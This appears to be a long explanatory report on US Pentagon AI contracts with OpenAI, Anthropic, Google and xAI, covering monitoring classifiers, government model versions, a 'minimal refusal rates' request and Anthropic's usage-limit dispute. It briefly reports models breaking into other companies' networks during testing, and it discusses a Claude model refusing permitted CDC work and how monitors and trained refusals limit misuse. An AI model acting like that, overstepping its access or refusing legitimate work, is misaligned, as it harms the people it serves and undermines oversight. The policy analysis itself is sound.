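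In early March, however, part of this protection was still a plan. Fortune wrote that OpenAI "plans to build" the technical systems, and according to The Decoder, Altman said the company would work out technical protections with the Pentagon step by step. These protections can also enforce some red lines better than others.

The cloud-only rule is most useful as a limit on autonomous weapons. A drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link can't rely on a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI said that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", which seems too strong, because software in a data centre could assign targets to weapons for as long as the link holds. The rule also has no effect on a model that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if that person approves them hastily. Laperruque gave the example of Israel's Lavender system, whose users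 spent less than a minute on each target it generated.

Surveillance is harder to block because a single query may look like ordinary data analysis. A classifier might receive a table of locations and a request to find people who visited two places. These don't show where the table came from, whether the people in it are Americans, or why the user wants to know. Watching a whole population takes a very large number of queries, so even a filter that misses most of them might detect the pattern, but only if someone keeps records of many queries and is allowed to examine them.

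High-stakes decisions are probably the hardest case. If an official asks the model to rank a thousand people by risk, the request looks the same whether the official then studies each file or just acts on the list. Only people inside the organization can see which of these the official does.

OpenAI's cleared employees might be the ones to read the classifiers' alerts, since staff at OpenAI's ordinary offices can't do so on a network with no outside connection. But the Pentagon controls what a cleared contractor may see, and the contractor can't take a concern about a secret operation to the public. The released part of the amendment gives the engineers a support role. OpenAI's statement gives the cleared researchers a role in safety, and any power they have to inspect or stop the system would presumably be in the redacted section. An engineer sent to help a headquarters use the model may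 well notice misuse without having the authority to prevent it.

It is also unclear what happens if a filter blocks something lawful. The Pentagon could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite the phrase about safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon had already tried to reduce such conflicts by asking for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to a document released to The Intercept. OpenAI says it rejected that request.

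OpenAI says it could end the contract over a violation if the two sides can't agree. Contractors rarely have that right under ordinary procurement rules. HigherGov lists this contract as an "other transaction agreement", a more flexible type in which OpenAI could have negotiated that right, but the public hasn't seen the clause. OpenAI would also have to weigh what happened to Anthropic after its disagreement with the Pentagon. So the technical safeguards probably add real protection against autonomous weapons and crude mass surveillance. To prevent other violations, OpenAI depends on the Pentagon's cooperation about as much as it would with a contract alone.

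### OpenAI's access compared with Anthropic's

OpenAI claimed that other developers had weakened their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's sworn account of Claude Gov partly supports this claim, since the company can't monitor or block anything on Pentagon systems. OpenAI, by contrast, says it runs its filters, updates them and checks the results.

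The Intercept reports that Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and that he said he did not know. With the access that OpenAI describes, its cleared staff might be able to find out in a similar case, though they probably couldn't tell the public.

OpenAI's account is less well tested, because it came in a public statement while critics accused the company of having given in, whereas Anthropic gave its account under oath. Both companies had an interest in what they said, Anthropic in showing that it could not interfere with a military system and OpenAI in showing that it could. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic's cleared engineers could also work on a deployed model with the Pentagon's permission. But if OpenAI's description is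 accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more power to interrupt or alter a service in use than Anthropic ever had, shortly before citing the risk of such interference against Anthropic.

### Weights, machines and control

Copies of OpenAI's weights have been on at least two isolated systems that OpenAI doesn't own, Microsoft's cloud for the intelligence agencies and the Venado supercomputer. Under the Pentagon agreement, they would presumably be stored in Amazon's classified cloud. OpenAI's refusal to supply edge devices suggests that the Pentagon doesn't get a copy it can move freely, but the published terms don't make this clear.

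OpenAI can change its filters more easily than the model because a new filter doesn't require training a new model, but any update still has to be transferred to the isolated network. The Pentagon decides who has access and can stop using the service, and Amazon could presumably interrupt it. On paper, OpenAI has the strongest position of any developer so far, but the government blacked out the section most likely to confirm this.

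The agreement to replace Claude with OpenAI's model took a day, but carrying it out took much longer. In March, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov was still the only model on classified networks because OpenAI's and xAI's models weren't ready. Given the o3 deployment at Los Alamos, this can be true only of the Pentagon's own networks. Even deployment on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, was slow. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for it on 9 February 2026 (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and ChatGPT arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

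According to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), the Pentagon should find OpenAI easier to replace than Claude was, because its May 2026 agreements also cover rivals such as Google and SpaceX. The Pentagon would have more trouble replacing the cloud than replacing OpenAI.

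## The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's June 2025 pilot was the first of four similar agreements, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The others were with Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, announced all four on 14 July. According to The Intercept, the work became the basis of the AI tools that the Pentagon later put on classified networks. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the contract papers through a lawsuit and reported on them in September 2026.

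The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wanted the companies to develop "agentic workflows", in which AI agents carry out tasks that staff used to do by hand. Breaking Defense compared these agents to virtual personal assistants for mundane jobs, but the CDAO also wanted to use them for intelligence and warfighting. According to the office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), it was already offering commercial models through an Army platform and through larger systems such as Maven. The four agreements paid for development work beyond this access.

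Little is public about what the companies built. By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under the pilot to analyze imagery and other intelligence data, separately from the work with Palantir, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

### Prototype agreements and their ceilings

The four companies signed prototype "other transaction agreements" instead of ordinary federal contracts, which follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its standard clauses on pricing, accounting, ownership of data and termination. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these agreements as flexible but legally binding instruments that the Pentagon uses to fund research and prototypes without all the rules of a traditional contract. The Pentagon and the company negotiate many of the terms that the regulation would otherwise set. This suits companies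 that have never sold to the military and don't want to overhaul their accounting to do so.

A prototype agreement can also lead to a much larger production contract. If the Pentagon chose the company through a competition and the prototype succeeds, US law lets the Pentagon award that contract without another competition. HigherGov lists the agreements as competed, so this route was probably open to all four companies.

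The ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may pay under an agreement without changing it. The government is legally committed only to the amount obligated. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives a value of $200,000,000 for each of that day's three awards but an obligation of only $1,999,998. OpenAI's award in June had the same two figures. The Pentagon therefore committed just under $8 million at signing, 1% of the four ceilings' $800 million total.

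The notice lists Anthropic, Google's public-sector subsidiary and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. xAI apparently holds its contract through AIQ Phase, since the CDAO named xAI among the four developers and no other award in the notice fits.

Later records show almost no further money. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, the entry for OpenAI, shows that by 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its value by one dollar. OpenAI had signed the amendment for classified networks a month earlier. The Pentagon may have paid for the classified work through another contract, such as one with a cloud provider, or the database may have been out of date.

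HigherGov's record for Anthropic, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, shows the original $1,999,998 and an end date of July 2027. This record is older, from August 2025, so it would not show any later payments. The end date matches Anthropic's announcement of a two-year agreement, but the Pentagon's notice had estimated that the work would finish in July 2026.

The companies also had military sales outside the four agreements. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists an obligation of $3.5 million, more than the total recorded under OpenAI's agreement with the $200 million ceiling. The ceilings are a poor guide to how much the Pentagon was paying AI developers, and $2 million is too little to make any of these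 companies financially dependent on the Pentagon.

### What the two sides agreed to share

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped The Intercept with its lawsuit. The government released the July 2025 agreements and some later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The stated purpose of the prototypes is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

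All four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the companies "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets. These datasets are test problems with known answers, which developers can use to measure how well a model does a particular job.

In return, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best models and tell it how those models perform, what people may soon use them for and how they expect the technology to develop. They also comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting AI. Their engineers and policy experts join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated situation and decide what they would do. A company might learn from such an exercise that officers expect a model to do something it does badly, which neither side would notice from a list of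 technical requirements.

One purpose of the Pentagon's briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies". A developer that learns in a classified briefing what an adversary is doing might train its next model differently or hold back a feature, though the published wording doesn't give the Pentagon the right to veto or delay a new model. The contracts also call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A developer could do this by adapting a copy for the government, without changing its commercial model.

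The benchmark datasets could make the companies easier to replace. If all four can test their models on the same military tasks, the Pentagon can compare the results and better judge what it would lose by switching. But a developer could train its model on the test problems, deliberately or by accident, which would raise its scores without much improving its performance in real work. To guard against this, the Pentagon would need to keep some of the problems secret from the companies. The published excerpts don't show whether it does.

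In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, raised concerns about xAI's access to sensitive government data and Grok's record of misinformation and antisemitic posts, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025). The released provision confirms that xAI could receive sensitive information, but it doesn't show what the company received. The same terms applied to its three competitors.

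The companies' advice on strategy creates a conflict of interest, because they are helping a customer decide how much of their product to buy. Under the contracts, the feedback should help ensure that AI capabilities "can be delivered and scaled". That wording seems to imply that the Pentagon should use more AI, and companies selling models are unlikely to disagree. Ordinary procurement rules limit when a contractor can compete to meet a requirement it helped write. Those rules don't automatically cover other transaction agreements, though the parties can write similar limits into them.

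### Developers as forecasters of risk

The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they try to predict what could go wrong with future models or how people might misuse them. According to the contracts, the Pentagon is asking the developers because they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can see what is coming next. It wants their help to "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

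Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that independent assessors should report on the risks of AI products instead of the companies that make them. Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that self-reporting is a conflict of interest and that letting AI developers settle questions of risk with "life-or-death consequences" undermines democracy. She thinks the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have emphasised dangers that make the companies look important, such as an AI arms race or threats to human existence.

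The Pentagon still has a good reason to ask the developers, because only they have used their unreleased models, and an outside assessor who waits for the release will be months late. But a developer may not be candid, since it gains from telling a military customer that its next model will be very powerful and loses from saying that the current one makes too many mistakes to trust with intelligence reports. Khlaaf probably goes too far in describing talk of existential risks as self-serving, because many researchers with nothing to sell also take those risks seriously. Her point about incentives applies more strongly to ordinary failures, such as a wrong summary, because disclosing them doesn't help a company's reputation.

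Khlaaf also mentioned recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She thought this cast doubt on whether the developers are fit to help design safeguards. The incidents show that the companies failed to contain their tests. But the public learned of them from the companies, which is some evidence that developers will report embarrassing risks, at least after something has happened.

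The companies' role under the quoted clauses is to help officials understand risks. They don't have the job of deciding whether a system is safe, so much depends on what the Pentagon does with a forecast. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the department would itself assess the models' opportunities and risks, but declined to give details. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the schedule of these four contracts, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing.

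That cut makes her objection more serious. A buyer with strong testers of its own can treat a developer's forecast as one source among several. Getting forecasts from four competitors also helps, because Google, for example, has no reason to hide a weakness in xAI's model, but it helps less with a risk that all four companies would prefer to play down.

### Differences between the companies

Most of the quoted language is the same for all four companies. The companies differ mainly in what each could supply and in how much of its paperwork the government had released. The middle column below draws on TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'* and, for xAI, on the statement from Warren's office. The last column lists company-specific details that The Intercept reported.

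| Company | Product on offer in 2025 | Details reported from its papers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Gov and custom national security models | Engineers who can work at combatant commands, and a fully redacted section on "System Oversight" |
| Anthropic | Claude Gov and Claude for Enterprise | None beyond the shared terms |
| Google | Its own AI chips, software for agents, and isolated cloud systems approved for IL6 and Top Secret | Briefings on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques", and seminars on responsible AI |
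| xAI | Grok | None beyond the shared terms |

Google was the only one of the four with a large cloud business, so it could supply the computers as well as the model. Intelligence usually passes from the government to companies, but Google's briefings on adversaries go the other way. Google has its own knowledge of foreign hackers because they attack its products and customers. The Intercept gives these briefings only as an example, so other companies may have agreed to something similar.

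The details for OpenAI come from its February 2026 amendment. By September, the government had not released the equivalent documents for Google and xAI. Anthropic will have no signed equivalent because it refused to accept that deployment without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Gaps in the record

As the project grew, the Pentagon added new deliverables to the agreements. The government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. This is a significant omission because the original agreements describe prototypes in general terms, and the additions would show what the Pentagon wanted after trying them. The Intercept's account also doesn't cover where the companies' weights would be stored, whether the Pentagon could keep a working copy after an agreement ended, or how much notice a company had to give before withdrawing.

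It is unclear whether all the documents The Intercept received are final. It had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. But according to its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the version of OpenAI's agreement with a request for "minimal refusal rates" was the signed one, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it wasn't final. OpenAI also called it a draft. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The terms that appear in all four companies' agreements are more certain, since nobody has publicly disputed them.

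These gaps matter more than they would in a contract for office software. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Jessica Tillipman argues that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. Congress can debate a law in public, but even its members had trouble learning the terms of these contracts. In her July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon was "releasing no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

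### Purchase or partnership

The agreements look more like a research partnership than a software purchase, because software customers don't usually brief the seller on their enemies, invite its staff to their exercises and ask for comments on their strategy. The CDAO said it wanted to improve the companies' understanding of national security needs and its own experience with AI. Established arms makers have long had similar relationships with the Pentagon. But frontier developers also sell closely related products to the public, so what they learn from the military could affect models that millions of civilians use.

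Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, and that the companies had signed contracts to build autonomous systems long before they announced their red lines. The papers support her on how closely the two sides planned to work. The quoted clause is weaker evidence for her claim about building autonomous systems, because it names them as one area in which the companies might refine their models. An autonomous system could be a weapon, a supply drone or a program that defends a network. The redacted deliverables might show which of these the Pentagon had in mind.

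The partnership was still fairly easy to leave in 2025 because the agreements had end dates, the Pentagon had committed little money, and it had three other developers if one dropped out. Amendments then made the partnership closer. Within nine months, OpenAI's pilot became a contract for classified networks, with company engineers helping at military headquarters. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the Pentagon also planned a working group of leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. Such a group could outlast any single contract.

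Replacing a developer after that would mean losing people who know both the model and the mission, even if another model could take over the work. The Pentagon reduced this risk by making the same arrangements with four companies. It would struggle much more if several of them withdrew at once, because few other American companies could offer comparable models.

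## Government versions of commercial models

Developers sell their government models under separate names, such as Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. A separate name can mean either that the developer trained a new model for the customer or that it only installed an existing one on different computers.

A developer can adapt a model for government use in roughly five ways. It can train the model further, which produces new weights. It can make the model refuse fewer requests, usually through the same training. It can add or remove software outside the model that monitors prompts and answers. It can also rewrite the usage policy or move the service to government-approved machines. Outsiders can usually confirm only the hosting, because it requires formal approval. For the other changes, they mostly rely on company announcements, though Anthropic also had to describe Claude Gov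 in court.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic built its Claude Gov models using feedback from government customers and restricted them to people who work in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Anthropic said the models refuse less often when they encounter classified information and better understand intelligence and defense documents. It also claimed that they handle important languages and dialects better and interpret cybersecurity data better.

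The claim about classified information has the most support. In its April 2026 court brief, Anthropic said that it had trained Claude Gov to handle such material and that the ordinary Claude might refuse to work with it. The other claims are only marketing, since the announcement includes no test scores and doesn't name the languages.

An ordinary model has some reason to be cautious with a document marked Secret, because one pasted into a public chatbot may well be a leak. On a secret network, such markings are routine. The model can't check who the user is or which network it is running on, so the developer has to train the government version for these different circumstances.

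Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. This could mean that it still refuses all dangerous requests and is less strict only about material marked classified, or that Anthropic ran the same tests and accepted different results. The announcement is too short to show which is right.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Permission for offensive cyber operations is of little use if the model won't help plan them, and the court did not say whether Anthropic had also trained Claude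 Gov to help with them.

Monitoring changed the most, because the risk-score monitor on Claude Gov can't intervene and Anthropic can't read its scores. The court did not say who can read them, but presumably the agency or the company hosting the model can. An inspector investigating suspected abuse could use the scores to find the prompts worth reading, but only after the model had answered them.

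The intended users of Claude Gov are less clear. Anthropic's announcement limited it to classified environments, but the court described an August 2025 agreement to deliver it to all three branches of government, where most work is unclassified. Anthropic may have used the name for more than one product.

### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The California court did not describe the prompts, but they were probably refused because developers train their models to be careful with questions about dangerous pathogens, since a few members of the public might want to make a weapon. CDC scientists have to ask such questions as part of their job.

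Anthropic apparently needed more than one step to fix the problem, since it called the problem "now almost resolved" in an email that later became part of the court record. The court did not explain the fix. On a commercial service, a developer can relax a filter for one customer, change the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or move the customer to another version. On an isolated network, the host would have to make any such change, and if the model's weights caused the refusal, the agency might have to wait for a new model.

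The government later cited the incident against Anthropic in court, but if anything it shows why an agency might want a government version.

### The three models on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, opened with Google's Gemini for Government. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, 2025) called it the first of several models. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government followed on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for IL5, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but dropped the plan after its dispute with Anthropic.

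In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). About 500,000 of them seemed to use it almost every day. Mazol said that when the second Trump administration began, only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI, through models built in-house. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day after Harper's article, reported a higher figure. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so either the 1.7 million was out of date or officials were counting in different ways.

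None of these figures shows how many people use AI on classified networks. A clerk who drafts a travel request with Gemini counts as a GenAI.mil user but may never log in to a secret system. ExecutiveGov quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying in mid-2026 that the department was "looking at" higher classification levels for GenAI.mil. In September Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS (the network for top secret information) and special access programs, which have even tighter limits on who may take part.

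The Pentagon has published much less about how the three models differ from the commercial ones. The table draws on Tucker, OpenAI and, for Grok, a Pentagon release quoted in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Product | Changes with some documentation | Claims without published detail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | IL5 clearance and added security functions | What the security functions are |
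| ChatGPT Mil | IL5 clearance, a separate environment, and security checks by DISA and the NSA | "Tailored to warfighter needs", with safeguards in the model itself |
| Grok for Government | IL5 clearance | Faster missions "with greater precision" |

Tucker gives the most detailed account of ChatGPT Mil. A defense official said controlled information "cannot be on a commercial model", so the Pentagon had to build a separate environment. A former official called the work arduous. Engineers have to find computing power, track what each user may see and anticipate what users will ask. While DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. An OpenAI official had expected to finish in early July, so the launch was almost two months late.

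These changes are mainly to what surrounds the model. The defense official also said that ChatGPT Mil was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model", which could mean different weights or another copy of the same weights. OpenAI called the product a "custom version", with safeguards in both the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses". The safeguards in the model suggest that OpenAI trained some behaviour for this customer, but it didn't say what. OpenAI said it would not use the Pentagon's data to train its public or commercial models.

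At launch, ChatGPT Mil offered chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs (saved sets of instructions for a repeated task), all of which commercial ChatGPT also has. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use such tools to fill in travel forms. Other suggested uses were reconciling supply records and drafting transport requirements. Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, so "warfighter needs" seems to refer mostly to administrative work.

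The description of Grok for Government is even less detailed. Starshield AI, which shares its name with SpaceX's satellite service for the military, sells the product. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the Pentagon's list of features: "deep-thinking inference", three reasoning modes, workspaces, projects and reusable "playbooks". Deep-thinking inference presumably means the model does more computation before it answers. The reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert) have the same names as modes in consumer Grok. The list doesn't mention different training, refusals or monitoring. This omission is notable because Senator Warren had objected to Grok's record of misinformation and antisemitic posts.

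### What users say GenAI.mil lacks

In September 2026, an official with access to GenAI.mil said the government tools were far behind the commercial ones (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The official, who pays for Claude at home, reported doing in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API access, so other programs couldn't send prompts to the models automatically. The official also couldn't build agents or use the models inside an email inbox.

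The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own count. Harper reports that, according to a senior official, staff had already used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents earlier in the year. The Pentagon may be counting agents that follow saved instructions inside the portal, which are easy to make and count, while the official who complained may mean agents that read email, open a database and file a form. Those agents need connections to other systems, which the official said were missing. That official's user account may also have lacked a feature that others had. The complaint reflects one anonymous person's experience, and another official told Vincent that they refused to look at any staff work that hadn't been through AI at least once.

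If the official is right, a government version may differ most from the commercial original in what it can connect to, and better weights wouldn't fix that.

With three models in one portal, the Pentagon could remove one fairly easily. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. But custom GPTs and Grok's playbooks are tied to particular products. If a supplier leaves, staff will have to rebuild whatever routine work they have built into its tools.

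### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In February 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating an update to OpenAI's pilot agreement. A version of the update, numbered P00003, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained that version and a separate document, dated 6 February, in which OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded P00003. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil three days later, so the request may have concerned that product, but the government redacted most of the surrounding text.

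Both sides deny that the clause is in the final contract, though the government's lawyer at first confirmed that it was. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the clause in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI objected. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, said there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

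These accounts can all be true if the two sides signed a later text with the same number. The signed P00003 would show whether they did. The available documents are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, because OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, but they are poor evidence of what OpenAI promised.

OpenAI could also have rejected the clause and still delivered a model that rarely refuses. A model refuses when its training has made refusal a likely answer to that kind of prompt. After initial training on large amounts of text, the developer collects sample prompts and has people or another model write or rank possible answers. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more likely. To make the model refuse classified material less often, the developer could write several thousand prompts with imitation classification markings, rank a helpful answer above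 a refusal for each, and train the model on those rankings.

A developer can make a model refuse less often without a contract clause requiring it. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Gov's lower refusal rate as a selling point. A clause would give the Pentagon grounds to reject a model that refused too often or to demand a better one.

The usage policy and the model's training can therefore conflict. The model may refuse a task that the policy permits, which an analyst will notice at once. It may also perform a task that the policy forbids, and this can go unnoticed for a long time, especially where the developer cannot see the prompts.

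Training is also imprecise. The weights contain no separate setting for classified documents, so a change meant for those documents can affect other requests that the model treats as similar. The developer has to test the new version on requests it should still refuse, and may overlook some of them.

### Whether government models should refuse less

One argument for fewer refusals is that military analysts have been vetted and have lawful reasons to ask about missile ranges, extremist propaganda or how an attack on a network works, while developers train public chatbots to be cautious because anyone might use them. A refusal delays the analyst, perhaps in an emergency, and the model may refuse one wording of a request but accept another. Users soon learn to rephrase until the model complies, which wastes more time and makes the safeguard less useful. Some would add that the law and the chain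 of command should decide what the armed forces do, rather than a company through its training of the model.

The case against training models to refuse less is strongest on isolated networks. The developer of Claude Gov can neither read prompts nor block answers there, so trained refusals may be its only technical safeguard that still works. Vetting users lowers the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it. A more compliant model may also be easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in a captured document or an email, though a developer can train against this separately.

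Another reason for a model to refuse a task is that it does the task badly. Anthropic's usage policy restricts uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". If a model declines to choose between two targets for this reason, training it to answer won't improve its choice, and an officer will get a fluent answer with no sign that the model is bad at the task.

A low refusal rate is also a bad measure of whether a model meets either side's aims. If staff send 1,000 prompts, 10 of them unlawful, a model that refuses only those 10 has a refusal rate of 1%. A model that answers everything has a rate of zero and would look better under a clause that required only minimal refusals. A model that refused 10 proper requests and answered all the unlawful ones would also score 1%.

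An evaluation should therefore report both how often the model refuses proper requests and how often it answers improper ones. Someone also has to decide which requests are improper, which is harder than counting refusals. The Pentagon's tests of Claude compared its behaviour with baseline models and human responses, so they could in principle have produced both rates, but the California court's description of the tests includes neither.

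Training a model to accept classified markings seems easy to justify, since a marking reveals little about whether the task is harmful. A general demand for as few refusals as possible is much harder to defend, because it treats correctly refusing to help with a crime as the same kind of failure as refusing to write a summary for an analyst. The Pentagon would do better to specify the tasks the model must perform and separately test whether it still declines the ones it should.

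## The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in addition to any limits trained into the model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A court in California found one designation unlawful in August 2026, and a court in Washington upheld the other in September.

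### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, an unclassified system. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon wanted a clause that let it, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

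Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, described these private negotiations as consistently respectful.

A new policy then made a compromise harder. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The passage was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a speech quoted by Tech Policy Press, Hegseth said the department would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Officials could previously have settled with Anthropic as one supplier among several, but an exception for the company would now go against Hegseth's own policy. The Pentagon still accepted somewhat similar limits from OpenAI seven weeks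 later.

Stephanie Pell, a guest on a Brookings podcast, called the episode "a terrible way to make public policy". She objected that a fight between one chief executive and one department was deciding, at least for a while, how the government may use AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The two limits and Anthropic's reasons

The limits were narrower than they sometimes appeared in the public argument. The limit on lethal autonomous warfare would cover a strike in which Claude chose the target and launched the weapon by itself, but apparently not one in which an officer approved a target that Claude had helped to find.

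Anthropic justified the limit on surveillance by saying that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise.

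This is a fairly ordinary position for a manufacturer, which usually knows better than the customer what its product can't do. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI in democracies. Improving the model would resolve a technical objection but may not resolve one of principle, so Michael could reasonably have doubted that a more reliable Claude would end the disagreement.

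The Pentagon denied wanting to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. This led a speaker on a Lawfare podcast to wonder whether the department was fighting for symbolic reasons or had a real use in mind that Anthropic would not support. No such use has become public. The dispute was mainly over who decides what the military may do with a model it has bought.

### From the ultimatum to the designations

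Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

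Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered in private to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounting. The government later conceded in California that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose this ban,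 but he never withdrew it.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement, with Michael dating his memorandum on the risk 2 March and Hegseth signing the designations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would write this to a company he believed might sabotage American forces.

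The designations covered less than Hegseth's post did. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. Customers were still worried, and more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with questions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

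### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answers

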